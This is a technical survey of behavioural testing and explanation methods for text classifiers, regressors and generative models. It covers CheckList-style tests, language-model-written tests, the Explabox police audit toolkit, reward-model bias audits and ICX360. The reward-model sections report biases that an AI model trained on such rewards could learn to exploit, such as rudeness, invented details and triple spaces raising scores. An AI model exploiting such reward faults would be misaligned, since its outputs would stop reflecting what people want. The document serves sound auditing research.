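Templates can also produce sentences unlike anything the model will encounter in use. All three commercial services failed at least 98% of sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." This is a real fault, but few customers write that way, so the figure is a poor guide to how many customer messages the services get wrong. Invariance tests on real messages are better for estimating that, provided the messages are a fair sample.

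**The tester decides what counts as correct**, and can be wrong. For example, a tester might reasonably write a directional test requiring that adding "bad" never makes a text more positive. The toy classifier from earlier sections fails this test on "not bad", but its output is correct because "not bad" is mild praise.

Other expectations depend on the tester's choices. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on data with only positive and negative labels, and the researchers chose to count probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral. The models then failed 94.6% and 81.8% of tests with neutral sentences like "The company is Australian." The tester also chooses how large a change counts as a failure. Kardkovács and colleagues treat a difference of more than 0.2 between two scores as significant, but cite earlier work that proposed 0.05.

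For hate speech, the expected label can depend on the country. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) had local experts consult each country's laws before choosing which groups the tests should treat as protected. Vulnerable workers are a protected group in the tests for Thailand but not in those for the other five countries.

### Tests written by language models

Writing templates by hand is slow. Xing and colleagues cite an estimate of about an hour for five to seven templates covering one or two capabilities, so researchers have increasingly given the work to language models. In *SYNTHEVAL* (2024), a language model writes varied test texts, and people look for and verify patterns in the difficult ones. Newer systems automate more of the process, so it matters how often the tests are wrong.

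Ng and colleagues measured this for hate speech tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Native speakers judged that 72% of the tests written by a language model met all the quality criteria, compared with 83% of those made from translated templates. The model-written tests had to meet stricter criteria, which included matching the intended target group and capability. They scored lowest on matching the capability, with averages from 0.47 for Indonesian to 0.70 for Thai. A sentence meant to test negation may therefore be a valid example of hate speech that has nothing to do with negation, which makes the grid misleading.

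Kardkovács and colleagues had language models write pairs of sentences that differed only in a social group. Filters removed 1,279 cases (17.6%), and two of the researchers then removed 635 more by hand. In one faulty pair, the model turned a Christian "Sunday school" into a Muslim "Friday school", which as far as the researchers knew does not exist. In others, it took "straight" to mean "directly".

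Rewriting existing texts also causes errors. Cho and colleagues used a language model for the more complicated changes and simple programs for the rest, then checked 967 reported failures by hand and found that only 62% were real. Most of the false alarms came from changes that altered the text too much or too little, such as a "typo" that turned "capital" into "apitpul". Others came from the software that compared answers, which is less of a problem for classifiers because their labels either match or don't.

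### Tests judged by language models

A second language model can filter out bad tests. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two such models on 529 pairs of restaurant reviews, in which people had edited one review to change its sentiment about the food or service. According to human labels, 83% of the edits had worked. Each model rejected 84% of the failed edits, which raised the share of correct pairs among those kept to 94%. But they also rejected half of the correct edits, in part for faults that the human labels did not cover. That loss is acceptable when new tests are easy to produce, but the rejected half may include the more difficult tests.

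*UNMASK* (2026) reports a similar figure for edits meant to leave the correct label unchanged. A human reviewer checked 100 edits that a language model had accepted and found that 94 kept the label: 49 of 50 online comments in a toxicity dataset, and 45 of 50 examples in which the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

An error rate of 6% is high relative to the 8% of tests that the classifier in the worked example failed. If 6% of the pairs were invalid and the classifier gave the two texts in each of those pairs different labels, three quarters of its failures would be false alarms.

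Using more judges may not solve this, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked a set of labels, and all 14 missed 26% of the invalid ones.

Xing and colleagues instead let five classifiers vote on whether each test's label is right. If no more than half agree with the label, a language model revises the test. When most of the classifiers share a fault, this can send good tests for revision. Four of the five models in the original CheckList experiments failed at least 84% of the sentences with a negation at the end, so a vote among them would have sent most of those tests for revision.

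Their system also drops tests that all five classifiers pass. The sentiment models they evaluated failed 30.9% of the remaining tests on average, compared with 16.0% of tests from human-written CheckList templates. The higher figure shows that the system collects difficult cases, but it is not an estimate of how often the models fail in ordinary use.

Recent studies still rely on people to check tests. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) audits four current language models with HateCheck, a set of 3,728 hate speech tests that people have validated. For *DecisionRobust* (2026), language models check whether an edit preserves the correct answer, but people also review every edited text. When reviewing every text is too expensive, testers can check a random sample of the failures by hand and report what share were real.

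## Explabox: a complete audit toolkit built for the Dutch police

Explabox is an open-source Python package that combines LIME explanations, CheckList failure rates and accuracy scores for text models, which would normally require several programs. Researchers at the Netherlands National Police and Utrecht University built it for the force's own audits.

### Why the police wanted one process

Robeer, Bron and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explabox* that police models have to satisfy developers, internal auditors, and legal and ethical oversight bodies. The force also analyses the same models and data repeatedly, so one audit's results should be comparable with the next. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to test and document high-risk systems before using them. According to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), the national audit office counted 433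 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested, and about half had not had a proper risk assessment.

A full audit with existing tools might combine AI Fairness 360 for fairness metrics, Alibi for explanations and CheckList for behavioural tests. Each has its own way of loading data, setting options and presenting results. An auditor could easily measure accuracy on one set of texts and fairness on a slightly different one without noticing. Robeer and colleagues say that combining tools this way makes audits hard to reproduce and results hard to present to different readers.

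An earlier version of the paper, *The Explabox* (2024), criticizes the alternatives more bluntly. It says that some don't work with recent versions of Python, some only test or only explain, and some give results that nobody can reproduce. It doesn't say which tools have which faults, so readers can't check each complaint.

### From a model to a report

Explabox has three layers. The first loads the model and data, the second analyses them, and the third presents the results. The model can be any Python callable, a model from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, or an ONNX file.

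An ONNX classifier may number its outputs instead of naming them. The example on the introductory page of Explabox's documentation therefore maps 0 to "negative", 1 to "neutral" and 2 to "positive". Swapping 0 and 2 by mistake would swap the negative and positive labels in every explanation. It would also sharply lower a good model's measured accuracy, so checking accuracy before generating explanations can reveal the mistake.

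Explabox's explanation methods use only a model's predictions, even if the model comes as an ONNX file, which contains its weights. The same audit therefore works on a model that the police have bought and can only query. The drawback is that Explabox doesn't use gradients when they are available.

The first layer also saves time by sending texts to the model in batches and reading data only when an analysis needs it (lazy loading). Explabox can also compute tokens and embeddings once and store them. These savings matter because comparing a model's accuracy on 10,000 texts before and after adding typos takes 20,000 predictions.

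The second layer offers four types of analysis:

| Analysis | Requires | Typical results |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | data | number of texts, labels and text lengths |
| Examine | data and model | accuracy and a list of misclassified texts |
| Explain | data and model | explanations of single predictions and summaries of a dataset |
| Expose | data and model | effects of typos, strange characters and changed names |

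The full audit requires black-box access to the model and labelled texts for measuring accuracy. An auditor who has bought a model without its training data must collect those texts.

For the third layer, Explabox's documentation lists interactive notebooks, web pages, JSON and YAML files, and plain Python objects. A developer can process the files while an oversight board reads the web page. But a new format doesn't make a difficult result easier to understand. In a Utrecht University master's thesis, *A User-Centered Explainable AI Visualization Study for Enhancing Decision Making*, law-enforcement decision makers could tell which features had influenced a risk classification but not which had contributed more. In *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement*, Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues argue that officers and the people affected by a decision need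 very different explanations.

### Random seeds and records

Many of these analyses involve random choices, such as which words LIME deletes or where a typo goes. A random seed is a number that determines these choices, so a second auditor who uses the same seed gets the same result. Explabox lets users control seeds in one place. It also records the parameters and the subset of data behind each result, so the second auditor knows what to rerun.

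Fixing the seed can hide the instability of methods like LIME, so auditors should still repeat important explanations with several seeds.

Records of settings also can't show whether the model has changed. A callable may send texts to a company's server, and the company may update the model between two audits. *The Explabox* lists better tracking of where models and data come from as future work.

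### Rebuilding old methods from parts

Explabox's explanations come from a separate package, text_explainability. *A generic explainability architecture for explaining text machine learning models* (Robeer, 2021) describes a set of modules that users can swap and combine. One module generates altered texts, and another fits a surrogate to the model's outputs. LIME combines word deletion with a weighted sum as the surrogate. Replacing the weighted sum with a decision tree gives a method like LORE, and using a tree that separates one label from the rest gives a Foil Tree.

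The toy classifier shows why this is useful. We can fit either surrogate to the same four texts and probabilities, with no new queries for the second. A weighted sum makes "bad" look almost irrelevant, while a decision tree shows that the positive label depends on both words. This difference must come from the surrogate. When two separate libraries give different explanations, the cause could just as easily be the way each one alters texts.

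Improving the module that generates altered texts, for example by making the texts more fluent, can improve every method that uses it. Robeer and colleagues also suggest new combinations, such as pairing Kernel SHAP's sampling with a rule-based surrogate.

Combining methods doesn't preserve their guarantees. Kernel SHAP's weights are designed so that a linear model fitted with them returns Shapley values, but they have no such justification for fitting rules. For a 20-word text, about 45% of the total weight goes to versions with only one or two words left or only one or two missing, so rules fitted with these weights may be inaccurate for versions with about half the words missing.

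The software also doesn't fully match the paper, which includes Anchors among the available methods. Explabox's reference page doesn't list Anchors as an option, and Robeer's package page still lists both Anchors and support for regression models as work to be done. An unrecognised method name produces an empty result instead of an error, and the documentation spells Kernel SHAP's name in three ways ("shap", "kernelshap" and "kernel_shap"), so auditors should check that the report contains every explanation they asked for.

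### Summarising a whole dataset

Explabox's global explanations summarise many texts at once. The simplest, **token frequency**, lists the most common words in texts with each label, 25 per label by default. The labels can be the true ones or the model's predictions, and comparing the two lists is often more informative than reading either alone. If "tired" appears in 30% of the reviews that a model labels negative but only 15% of those that are really negative, the model may be treating the word as too strong a sign of a bad review.

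Common words aren't necessarily useful for telling labels apart. **Token informativeness** therefore ranks words by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a word is present reduces uncertainty about the label:

I = Σ p(w, y) × log₂ [ p(w, y) / (p(w) × p(y)) ]

Here *w* is whether the word is present, *y* is the label, and the sum covers every combination of the two. Suppose a model labels 50 reviews negative and 50 positive. If "pain" appears in 40 negative and 40 positive reviews, its mutual information is 0, although the word is common. If "awful" appears in 20 negative reviews and no positive ones, its mutual information is 0.24 bits, out of a possible 1.

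Neither method alters the texts, so both show only which words occur with which labels. If "awful" always appeared with the name of one drug, the two words would get the same score even if only one of them affected the model's output. To learn which one does, an auditor would have to remove each word separately.

**Prototypes** are real texts that represent a dataset. Explabox turns every text into a row of numbers, by default its TF-IDF values. The k-medoids method then picks *k* texts to minimize the total distance from every text to its nearest pick.

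The default method, MMD-Critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo introduced in 2016, also finds **criticisms**, which are texts that the prototypes represent poorly. It picks prototypes that make the following quantity small:

MMD² = average similarity within the dataset − 2 × average similarity between the dataset and the prototypes + average similarity within the prototypes

It then looks for texts whose average similarity to the dataset differs most from their average similarity to the prototypes, with an extra term that favours variety.

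Suppose a dataset has 45 reviews of contraceptives, 45 of antidepressants and 10 of eye drops. For simplicity, two reviews have a similarity of 1 if they are about the same type of drug and 0 otherwise. The best two prototypes are a contraceptive review and an antidepressant review. An eye-drop review has an average similarity of 0.10 to the dataset and 0 to the prototypes, a difference of 0.10. For the other reviews, these averages are 0.45 and 0.50, a difference of 0.05. The first criticism would therefore be an eye-drop review.

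Although these methods are listed under "explain", the default version does not explain the model. The prototypes depend only on the texts, so replacing the classifier would leave them unchanged. The methods are still useful for deciding what to examine next. An auditor with time to read ten LIME explanations could choose five prototypes and five criticisms to cover both typical and unusual texts.

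### The drug-review demonstration

Explabox's *Example Usage* walks through an audit of a classifier that labels patients' drug reviews as negative, neutral or positive. The demonstration uses a small subset of a dataset of over 200,000 reviews with ratings from 1 to 10. The documentation defines negative as 1–5, neutral as 5–6 and positive as 6–10, so ratings of 5 and 6 each belong to two categories. Anyone running a real audit would need to resolve this overlap first, because it affects which predictions count as errors.

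The first test produces a local explanation of the prediction for "Hate this medicine so much!", using LIME by default. The sentence has only five words, which can be kept or removed in just 32 ways, so hundreds of samples will mostly be repeats. If "hate" gets most of the weight, an auditor may conclude that the word strongly influences this prediction. If "medicine" does, the auditor should check whether the model also scores favourable sentences lower when they mention medicine. Neither result would show how the model handles "I hate that I didn't try this sooner".

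Explabox adds typos to every review in the test set and compares the model's performance before and after. This assumes that the typos don't change the correct labels. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 78% would suggest that typos of this kind do little harm to overall accuracy, but the model could still be very sensitive to them. On 1,000 reviews, this fall could mean that 120 correct predictions became wrong while 100 wrong ones became correct. Counting the changed predictions would reveal this.

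The demonstration also includes an exercise on whether random typos harm performance, but the code in its hint adds two exclamation marks to each review instead of typos. Anyone who copied it could report that the model was robust to typos without having tested any. They would catch the mistake by looking at a few of the altered texts.

**The input-range test** sends the model random strings of up to 6,000 characters, including emojis, spaces and Cyrillic letters, to see whether any make it fail. By default, it sends 100 strings with a seed of 0, according to Explabox's reference page. If all 100 succeed, an auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such strings would cause a failure. Rerunning the test with the same seed adds no evidence because it sends the same strings.

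Success here means only that the model returned an answer. A classifier that ignored everything after the first few hundred words would pass, even if the patient's complaint came at the end of a long review. Random strings are also a poor test of what a determined attacker could do.

In an example on the reference page, Explabox fills in the pattern "I {like|love} {name} from {city}!" 50 times and checks that every prediction is "positive". This is stricter than CheckList's invariance test because it specifies the correct label, so a model that always predicts "neutral" would fail.

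If 45 of the 50 sentences pass, the model fails on some simple positive sentences, but this doesn't show that it treats people differently because of their names. The verb, name and city all vary at once, and the five failures might all contain "like". To isolate the effect of the name, an auditor would have to change only the name. A drug-review model might also do badly because the sentences aren't about drugs.

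Random names may not include the groups that matter. *Sensitivity testing (fairness, robustness & safety) for text machine learning models* (Robeer, 2021) shows how to generate male and female names in Dutch and Russian and record each name's group, so that an auditor can compare the groups directly.

One of the demonstration's patterns has a doubtful expected label. It produces sentences in which a friend "dislikes this medicine", followed by either "It is terrible!" or "It is not terrible!" The expected label is negative for both, but a reasonable person might call the second neutral.

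Robeer gives a police example in Utrecht University's *An AI toolkit for uncovering hidden biases in police algorithms*. If a system flags "I'll DESTROY you!" as a threat, its output should stay the same when someone adds "tomorrow" or removes the capitals. This is sensible for a label, but a score for how serious the threat is might justifiably change a little when "tomorrow" is added, because naming a day makes the threat more specific.

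**Fairness metrics need checking too.** Explabox can compare error rates between groups, but the documentation of text_sensitivity, the package behind these tests, gives wrong formulas for two of them. It defines the false positive rate as FP/(TN + FN) instead of FP/(FP + TN), and the formula for the false negative rate has a similar error. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30 of 50 harmless messages and misses 10 of 50 threats. The false positive rate is 60%, but the documented formula gives 100%. The code may still be correct, which an auditor can check by running it on a small example like this. False positive rates were central to ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS, so an error here could change an audit's conclusion.

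### How other general toolkits differ

Explabox covers fewer kinds of data or methods than the other general toolkits, but unlike them, it takes the user through a complete audit of a text model.

| Toolkit | Kinds of data | Main organising idea |
|---|---|---|
| Explabox | text | the steps of an audit |
| AI Explainability 360 | tables, images and text | what a method explains and what access it needs |
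| DALEX | mainly tables | one wrapper for every model |
| OmniXAI | tables, images, text and time series | one interface for every kind of data |

IBM's toolkit shows what level of access an explainer needs by giving black-box and white-box explainers separate base classes, which are templates that programmers extend to add new methods (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, *AI Explainability 360*, 2022). This works better for someone who has the weights and wants to know which additional methods they allow.

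IBM also matches methods to readers. In its loan demonstration, a data scientist gets a model simple enough to read in full, while a customer gets an explanation of one decision. Explabox can show each of them the same result in a different format, but it leaves the choice of method to the user.

DALEX began as an R package that needs only to be able to call a model's prediction function (Biecek, 2018). Its charts can show several models together, which helps a team choose between them, whereas Explabox's developers list model comparison as future work. Baniecki, Kretowicz and colleagues (2020) brought the design to Python in *dalex* and added fairness checks and an interactive dashboard.

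Some of DALEX's methods don't transfer easily to text. For example, DALEX can measure how much a model relies on floor area in its predictions about apartments by shuffling the floor-area column between apartments and seeing how much worse the predictions get. A text has no fixed columns to shuffle, so someone first has to decide what counts as a feature.

*OmniXAI* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2022) describes a single library meant to cover many kinds of data, models and explanations. This suits a company that wants the same interface for its image and text models, but the library's breadth can make gaps easy to miss. For example, OmniXAI's LIME tool for text works only with classifiers, according to Salesforce's *omnixai.explainers.nlp.agnostic package*.

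### Does it help auditors?

The Explabox paper describes the software but doesn't test whether auditors find more faults with it, work faster or reach better conclusions. There is some evidence that the police use it. *The Explabox* describes the approach as "developed and used" at the force, and the 2025 paper thanks police staff for development, testing and usage. But there seems to be no published audit of a named police model showing what the toolkit found or missed.

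Public interest looks modest. Ecosyste.ms' *explabox* recorded 17 GitHub stars and 28 downloads in a month. The testing package had 389 downloads in the latest 30 days and about 70,000 in total, according to pepy.tech's *text-sensitivity*, but those figures include automated downloads. Neither source measures how often the police run the software internally.

IBM's toolkit has somewhat better evidence. Arya and colleagues describe a large company whose text classifier sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories. Experts judged about 80% of the toolkit's explanations of misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method similar to LIME. The toolkit's explanations came from a white-box method, which Explabox doesn't offer. The experts also judged only whether the explanations were plausible, not whether they were faithful, and the toolkit's own developers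 wrote the report.

Asking police auditors whether they like Explabox would not settle the matter either. In a 2023 study listed in Utrecht University's *Responsible and transparent AI*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that front-line public employees trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment. If auditors treat explanations the same way, they may accept the ones that match their expectations without checking them. CheckList's developers ran a more useful kind of study, counting the faults people found with and without their tool. A similar study could give one group of auditors Explabox and another the separate libraries, then compare the faults each group found and the time it took.

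## Reward models and other text regressors: explaining a score

Most of the methods so far were built for classifiers, where the obvious question is why the model chose one label over another. With a regressor, the user has to decide what to compare the score with and how large a change matters.

### An essay graded 6.2 out of 10

Suppose a model gives an essay 6.2 out of 10. The essay consists of an argument and a long quotation, and we run the model on all four versions made by keeping or deleting each part.

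| Parts kept | Grade | At least 5? | At least 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | no | no |
| quotation | 4.4 | no | no |
| argument | 5.8 | yes | no |
| both | 6.2 | yes | yes |

The Shapley values are 3.3 for the argument and 1.9 for the quotation, which add up to the 5.2 points between the full essay and an empty page. A teacher can read these values directly because they are in grade points. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, consider this an advantage of regression, since a share of a price or an amount of energy is easier to use than a share of a classifier's abstract score. This advantage applies only to methods, such as SHAP, whose shares add up.

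The teacher may want to compare the essay's 6.2 with a bare pass of 5 rather than with the score for an empty page. Letzgus and colleagues argue that the user should choose this reference value. One of their suggestions is to subtract it from every output and replace negative results with zero. With a reference of 5, the four versions score 0, 0, 0.8 and 1.2, so the argument gets 1.0 point and the quotation 0.2. The quotation's share of the credit falls from 37% to 17%. The adjustment may introduce some bias, but the result is closer to what the teacher wants to know.

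**Anchors for scores need a tolerance band.** An anchor preserves a label, but almost any edit will move a grade slightly away from 6.2. If we accept grades within 0.5 of the original, the argument alone is an anchor, because both versions that contain it score within that range. If we accept only grades within 0.3, the anchor must also include the quotation, because the version with the argument but no quotation scores 5.8. The rule is therefore hard to interpret unless the tool also reports the band.

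**Behavioural tests need a tolerance, the largest change in score that still passes.** If a different student name lowers the grade from 6.2 to 6.0, the model passes with a tolerance of 0.25 and fails with a tolerance of 0.1. A sensible tolerance depends on how people use the grade. At a school that rounds to the nearest half point, even a rise from 6.2 to 6.3 changes the reported grade from 6.0 to 6.5. The tester should also look at the average change, because a model that lowers the grade by 0.2 for every name from one group still passes every test at 0.25.

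Tests of explanations, such as deleting the highlighted words, also need adjusting. If deleting one sentence lowers the grade by 0.5 and deleting another raises it by 0.5, deleting both may leave it unchanged at 6.2, as if neither mattered. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, therefore ranks features in regression tasks by the absolute size of their contributions.

### Tools that accept only classifiers

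OmniXAI's LIME tool for text takes a callable but works only with classifiers, although LIME's mathematics also works for regressors. The tool is limited because its interface expects one column of probabilities per category and by default explains the most probable category. OmniXAI's SHAP tool for text is more restricted. Salesforce's documentation describes its input as a callable but lists only the Transformers library's text-classification pipeline as supported. A third tool, L2X, accepts regressors, but it has to train its own networks and calls for the original model's training data, which a black-box user may not have.

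A user can get around the limit by cutting the score into classes, but this throws away information. The last two columns of the essay table show Shapley values for the same model and essay under two cuts. With a cut at 5, the argument gets all the credit for the pass and the quotation gets none. With a cut at 6, each gets half. Neither explanation shows that adding the quotation to the argument is worth only 0.4 points. Letzgus and colleagues point out that many different functions share the same decision boundary, so explaining the class can distort the explanation of the amount.

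A better workaround is to return the score as the only column of the output array and have LIME explain that column. This should work with the original LIME library.

### Why only differences between rewards matter

Reward models are probably the most influential text regressors. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and developers train language models to produce answers that score highly. A fault in the reward model can therefore cause a recurring fault in the language model's answers.

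People usually provide the training data by comparing two answers to the same prompt and choosing the better one. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where *r* is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function. As He, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RewardExplainer*, training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's.

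Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 1. The predicted probability is σ(2), or 0.88. Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same probability and the same training loss, so the training data cannot determine which pair is right. Each prompt's scores could even be shifted by a different constant, because training never compares answers to different prompts. An answer about cooking that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer about tax that scores 1. The size of the difference between answers to the same prompt is meaningful, since a gap of 4 raises the probability to 0.98.

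Some reward models learn from ratings of qualities such as correctness, so their scores follow the rating scale. Reward models more commonly learn from comparisons between answers, and for these it is useful to explain why one answer scored higher than another.

### Rewriting answers until the preference flips

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains a reward model's choice between two answers. This choice is a classification task with two labels, so a counterfactual explanation can show what would reverse it.

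The method uses 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness, verbosity and appropriateness. For each one, GPT-4o identifies the relevant words in an answer, then rewrites the answer around those words to make the preferred answer worse or the rejected answer better. This produces 30 rewrites per comparison, and the reward model scores them all.

Jiang and colleagues tested three small open-source reward models from the OpenAssistant community. Two were versions of DeBERTa with 0.4 billion parameters, and the third was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion. The method found at least one reversal from each side in 69% of comparisons on a dataset about harmful requests, 80% on a helpfulness dataset, and only 33% on a third dataset, where the answers were much longer. Two simpler ways of generating rewrites never exceeded 26%.

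Counting how often changing each attribute reversed the preference gave a global picture of each model. The second DeBERTa model stood out on the harmful requests, where making its preferred answer more harmful often reversed its choice. It was the only one of the three models trained on that dataset, so this result is good evidence that the method detects real differences.

Two models can also rank answers the same way for different reasons. In one example, both DeBERTa models gave the higher score to an answer that withheld private information about a phone number's owner. The first model's ranking flipped when the rewrite changed the answer's manner or assertiveness. The second model's ranking flipped only for the rewrites that targeted sensitivity and informativeness, so it seemed to depend more on privacy.

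The most striking fault was that rudeness could raise an answer's score. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, adding disrespectful language to the preferred answer had this effect. The researchers then tested 110 pairs of answers meant to differ only in the phrase "the hell", such as "What do you mean?" and "What the hell do you mean?" The Pythia model scored the rude version higher in 75% of pairs, and the DeBERTa models did so in 51% and 56%. Two stronger models with 8 billion parameters still did so in 30% and 15%.

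The original clue would not have shown up in flip rates alone, because raising the score of an answer that is already winning doesn't reverse the preference. Flip rates also depend on how close the two scores were before the edit. If one answer leads by 0.1, a trivial edit can reverse the preference, but if it leads by 5, even a serious fault may not. The changes in score are therefore worth reporting as well as the flips.

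### Rewrites that change too much

A language model asked to change one attribute of a text often changes others. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever attribute it is told to change. Suppose a gloomy answer with typos scores 2.0, a cheerful rewrite without typos scores 2.5, and the reward model's score depends only on typos. Someone who simply compared the two scores would wrongly attribute the whole 0.5 increase to cheerfulness.

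They solve this by rewriting the answer twice. The second rewrite makes the cheerful version gloomy again but leaves the typos corrected, so it also scores 2.5. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, which is zero. Reber and colleagues proved that the average of these differences is unbiased if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute. The second condition fails if, for example, formality is the attribute under test and typos lower the score more in a formal answer than in a casual one.

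He et al. test explanations by rewriting the answers that a reward model scored. Their system proposes a behaviour in ordinary language, then rewrites the lower-scoring answer to add it and the higher-scoring answer to remove it. The explanation passes if the first score rises and the second falls. Across three reward models, about 19% to 23% of explanations from Jiang et al.'s method passed, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's direct suggestions. Training an explainer on the results of such tests raised the pass rate to between 38% and 48%, still under half. Some of the failures may be due to poor rewrites rather than wrong explanations.

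### Searching for biases through queries

The simplest search tests whether one suspected feature affects the score. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), researchers generated two similar answers to each of 1,000 prompts, one with the word "AI" and one without it. The reward model under test gave the answers with "AI" an average score of 5.84 and those without it 5.23, and it scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of pairs. Four outside reward models tended to score the answer without "AI" higher, which suggests that the answers with "AI" were not simply better.

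This only works if someone already suspects the word. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) also automates the choice of what to test, using only inputs and outputs. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features that might raise the score. Other language models add or remove each feature, and the search keeps the most promising candidates and generates variations on them. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model gives answers with it higher scores on average but a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the answers without it.

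They searched 20 topics using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that led a major reward-model ranking at the time. Seven topics produced 17 candidate biases, and 10 of these held up on new prompts. The oddest candidate was a preference for triple spaces between words. The search found it by accident, after one sampled answer contained a typo. Spelling errors and repeated words lowered the score, but extra spaces raised it. A list of attributes written in advance would probably not include triple spaces, which is a good argument for an open-ended search.

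A more worrying bias appeared in answers to questions about events that never happened. Adding invented details to these answers raised their scores by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size corresponds to a 93% chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer, but the judge preferred the version with invented details in only 16% of pairs.

The search can still miss many biases. When Wang and colleagues added artificial biases to a reward model, the first step found them most reliably when some sampled answers had the feature and others did not. The search will also miss any bias that the judge shares. A language model trained on these rewards may never learn to use triple spaces, because it would hardly ever produce them.

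Researchers can test every possible answer when answers are very short. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, took the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, which took about 128,000 or 256,000 queries for each of ten reward models. The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer, and the models overvalued common tokens. They also gave low scores to words for some groups of people. One small model scored "blacks" about as low as "killers". The researchers suggest that this may be a side effect of training against harmful content. One-word answers are unusual, so these scores may not predict how a model treats the same words in a full paragraph. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value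 Biases from Pretraining*, link differences in the values that reward models favour to their base language models.

Known biases also persist in new forms. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise or padded. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose it less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. On questions they could otherwise answer correctly, all five models favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

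Comparing scores was enough to find these faults, but repairing them required access to the models' internals. Fein and colleagues removed the part of the activations associated with each bias. This reduced the problems with length and with penalties for expressing uncertainty. However, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with right ones.

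### Testing essay scorers

Automated essay scorers show why a test of numeric output should report both the direction and the size of a change. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, altered 2,600 student essays and scored them with five models that were recent at the time. They added song lyrics, false statements or unrelated Wikipedia sentences, deleted or shuffled sentences, and introduced grammatical errors, changing up to 25% of an essay's length. They expected every change to lower the score.

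The essay questions had different scales, so the researchers reported changes as a percentage of the score range. One point is a third of the range on a scale from 0 to 3 but less than 2% on a scale from 0 to 60.

In one set of tests, the EASE model gave 80% of the altered essays a higher score, but the changes averaged less than 5% of the score range. Another model, Memory-Nets, raised about half of the scores by an average of 23.5% of the range and lowered the rest by a similar amount. These increases and decreases would nearly cancel out in an average, which would make a very erratic model look stable.

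The researchers also submitted computer-generated gibberish. The BERT-based model gave it an average score of 53 out of 60. The paper concludes that almost all the models gave gibberish at least 60% of the available marks, but its own figures show that two of the five never did.

To check their expectations, Kabra and colleagues recruited 200 people to score a selection of the altered essays. The share who lowered the score ranged from 69% for shuffled sentences to 92% for added song lyrics. But 14.5% gave the shuffled essays a higher score, so a model that raises the score of a shuffled essay is not always wrong. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), a follow-up on the causes, found that essay-scoring models treated an essay largely as a bag of words, which would explain why shuffling the sentences often lowered their scores so little.

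## ICX360: explaining models that generate text

LIME and SHAP can explain a reward model with little adjustment because it returns a number. A model that writes summaries returns text, which can't be used directly in a regression. Its input may be a whole report, and it has to write a new summary for every query, so explaining one paragraph with LIME's default of 5,000 queries would take a lot of compute.

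A text generator doesn't output a number to explain, so the SHAP library treats each output token as a separate classification. This can produce 12,000 scores for a 400-token article and a 30-token summary, and someone who wants to know where the summary came from must first choose which output tokens to look at.

IBM released ICX360 (In-Context Explainability 360), an open-source toolkit for explaining models that generate text, in November 2025. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes its two black-box methods. MExGen scores parts of the input by their influence on the answer, and CELL looks for a small change to the prompt that alters the answer in a chosen way. A third, white-box method uses gradients. The black-box methods also run smaller models to compare or rewrite texts, and the code's home page, IBM's *ICX360*, recommends having enough computing power, such as GPUs.

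### Text alone, or text and probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Some services return only the finished text, and others also return probabilities. Wei and colleagues call access to text alone "truly black-box" and access to token probabilities "dark-grey-box".

In both cases, methods like LIME need a number for each altered input. ICX360 gets it from a scalarizer, a function that turns an output into a number. If probabilities are available, the scalarizer can measure how likely the model would be to write its original answer after part of the input is gone. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, the paper that introduced MExGen, use the average log probability of the answer's tokens:

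S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the altered input and y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original answer. Suppose the answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 given the full input. The score is −0.16. If deleting a sentence cuts the first probability to 0.3, the score falls to −0.71, so the sentence gets an importance of 0.55. For a one-token answer, the score is a single log probability, like the one a LIME user might explain for a classifier.

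A service that lists only the few most likely tokens may not be enough, because a deletion can make a token from the original answer so unlikely that it drops off the list.

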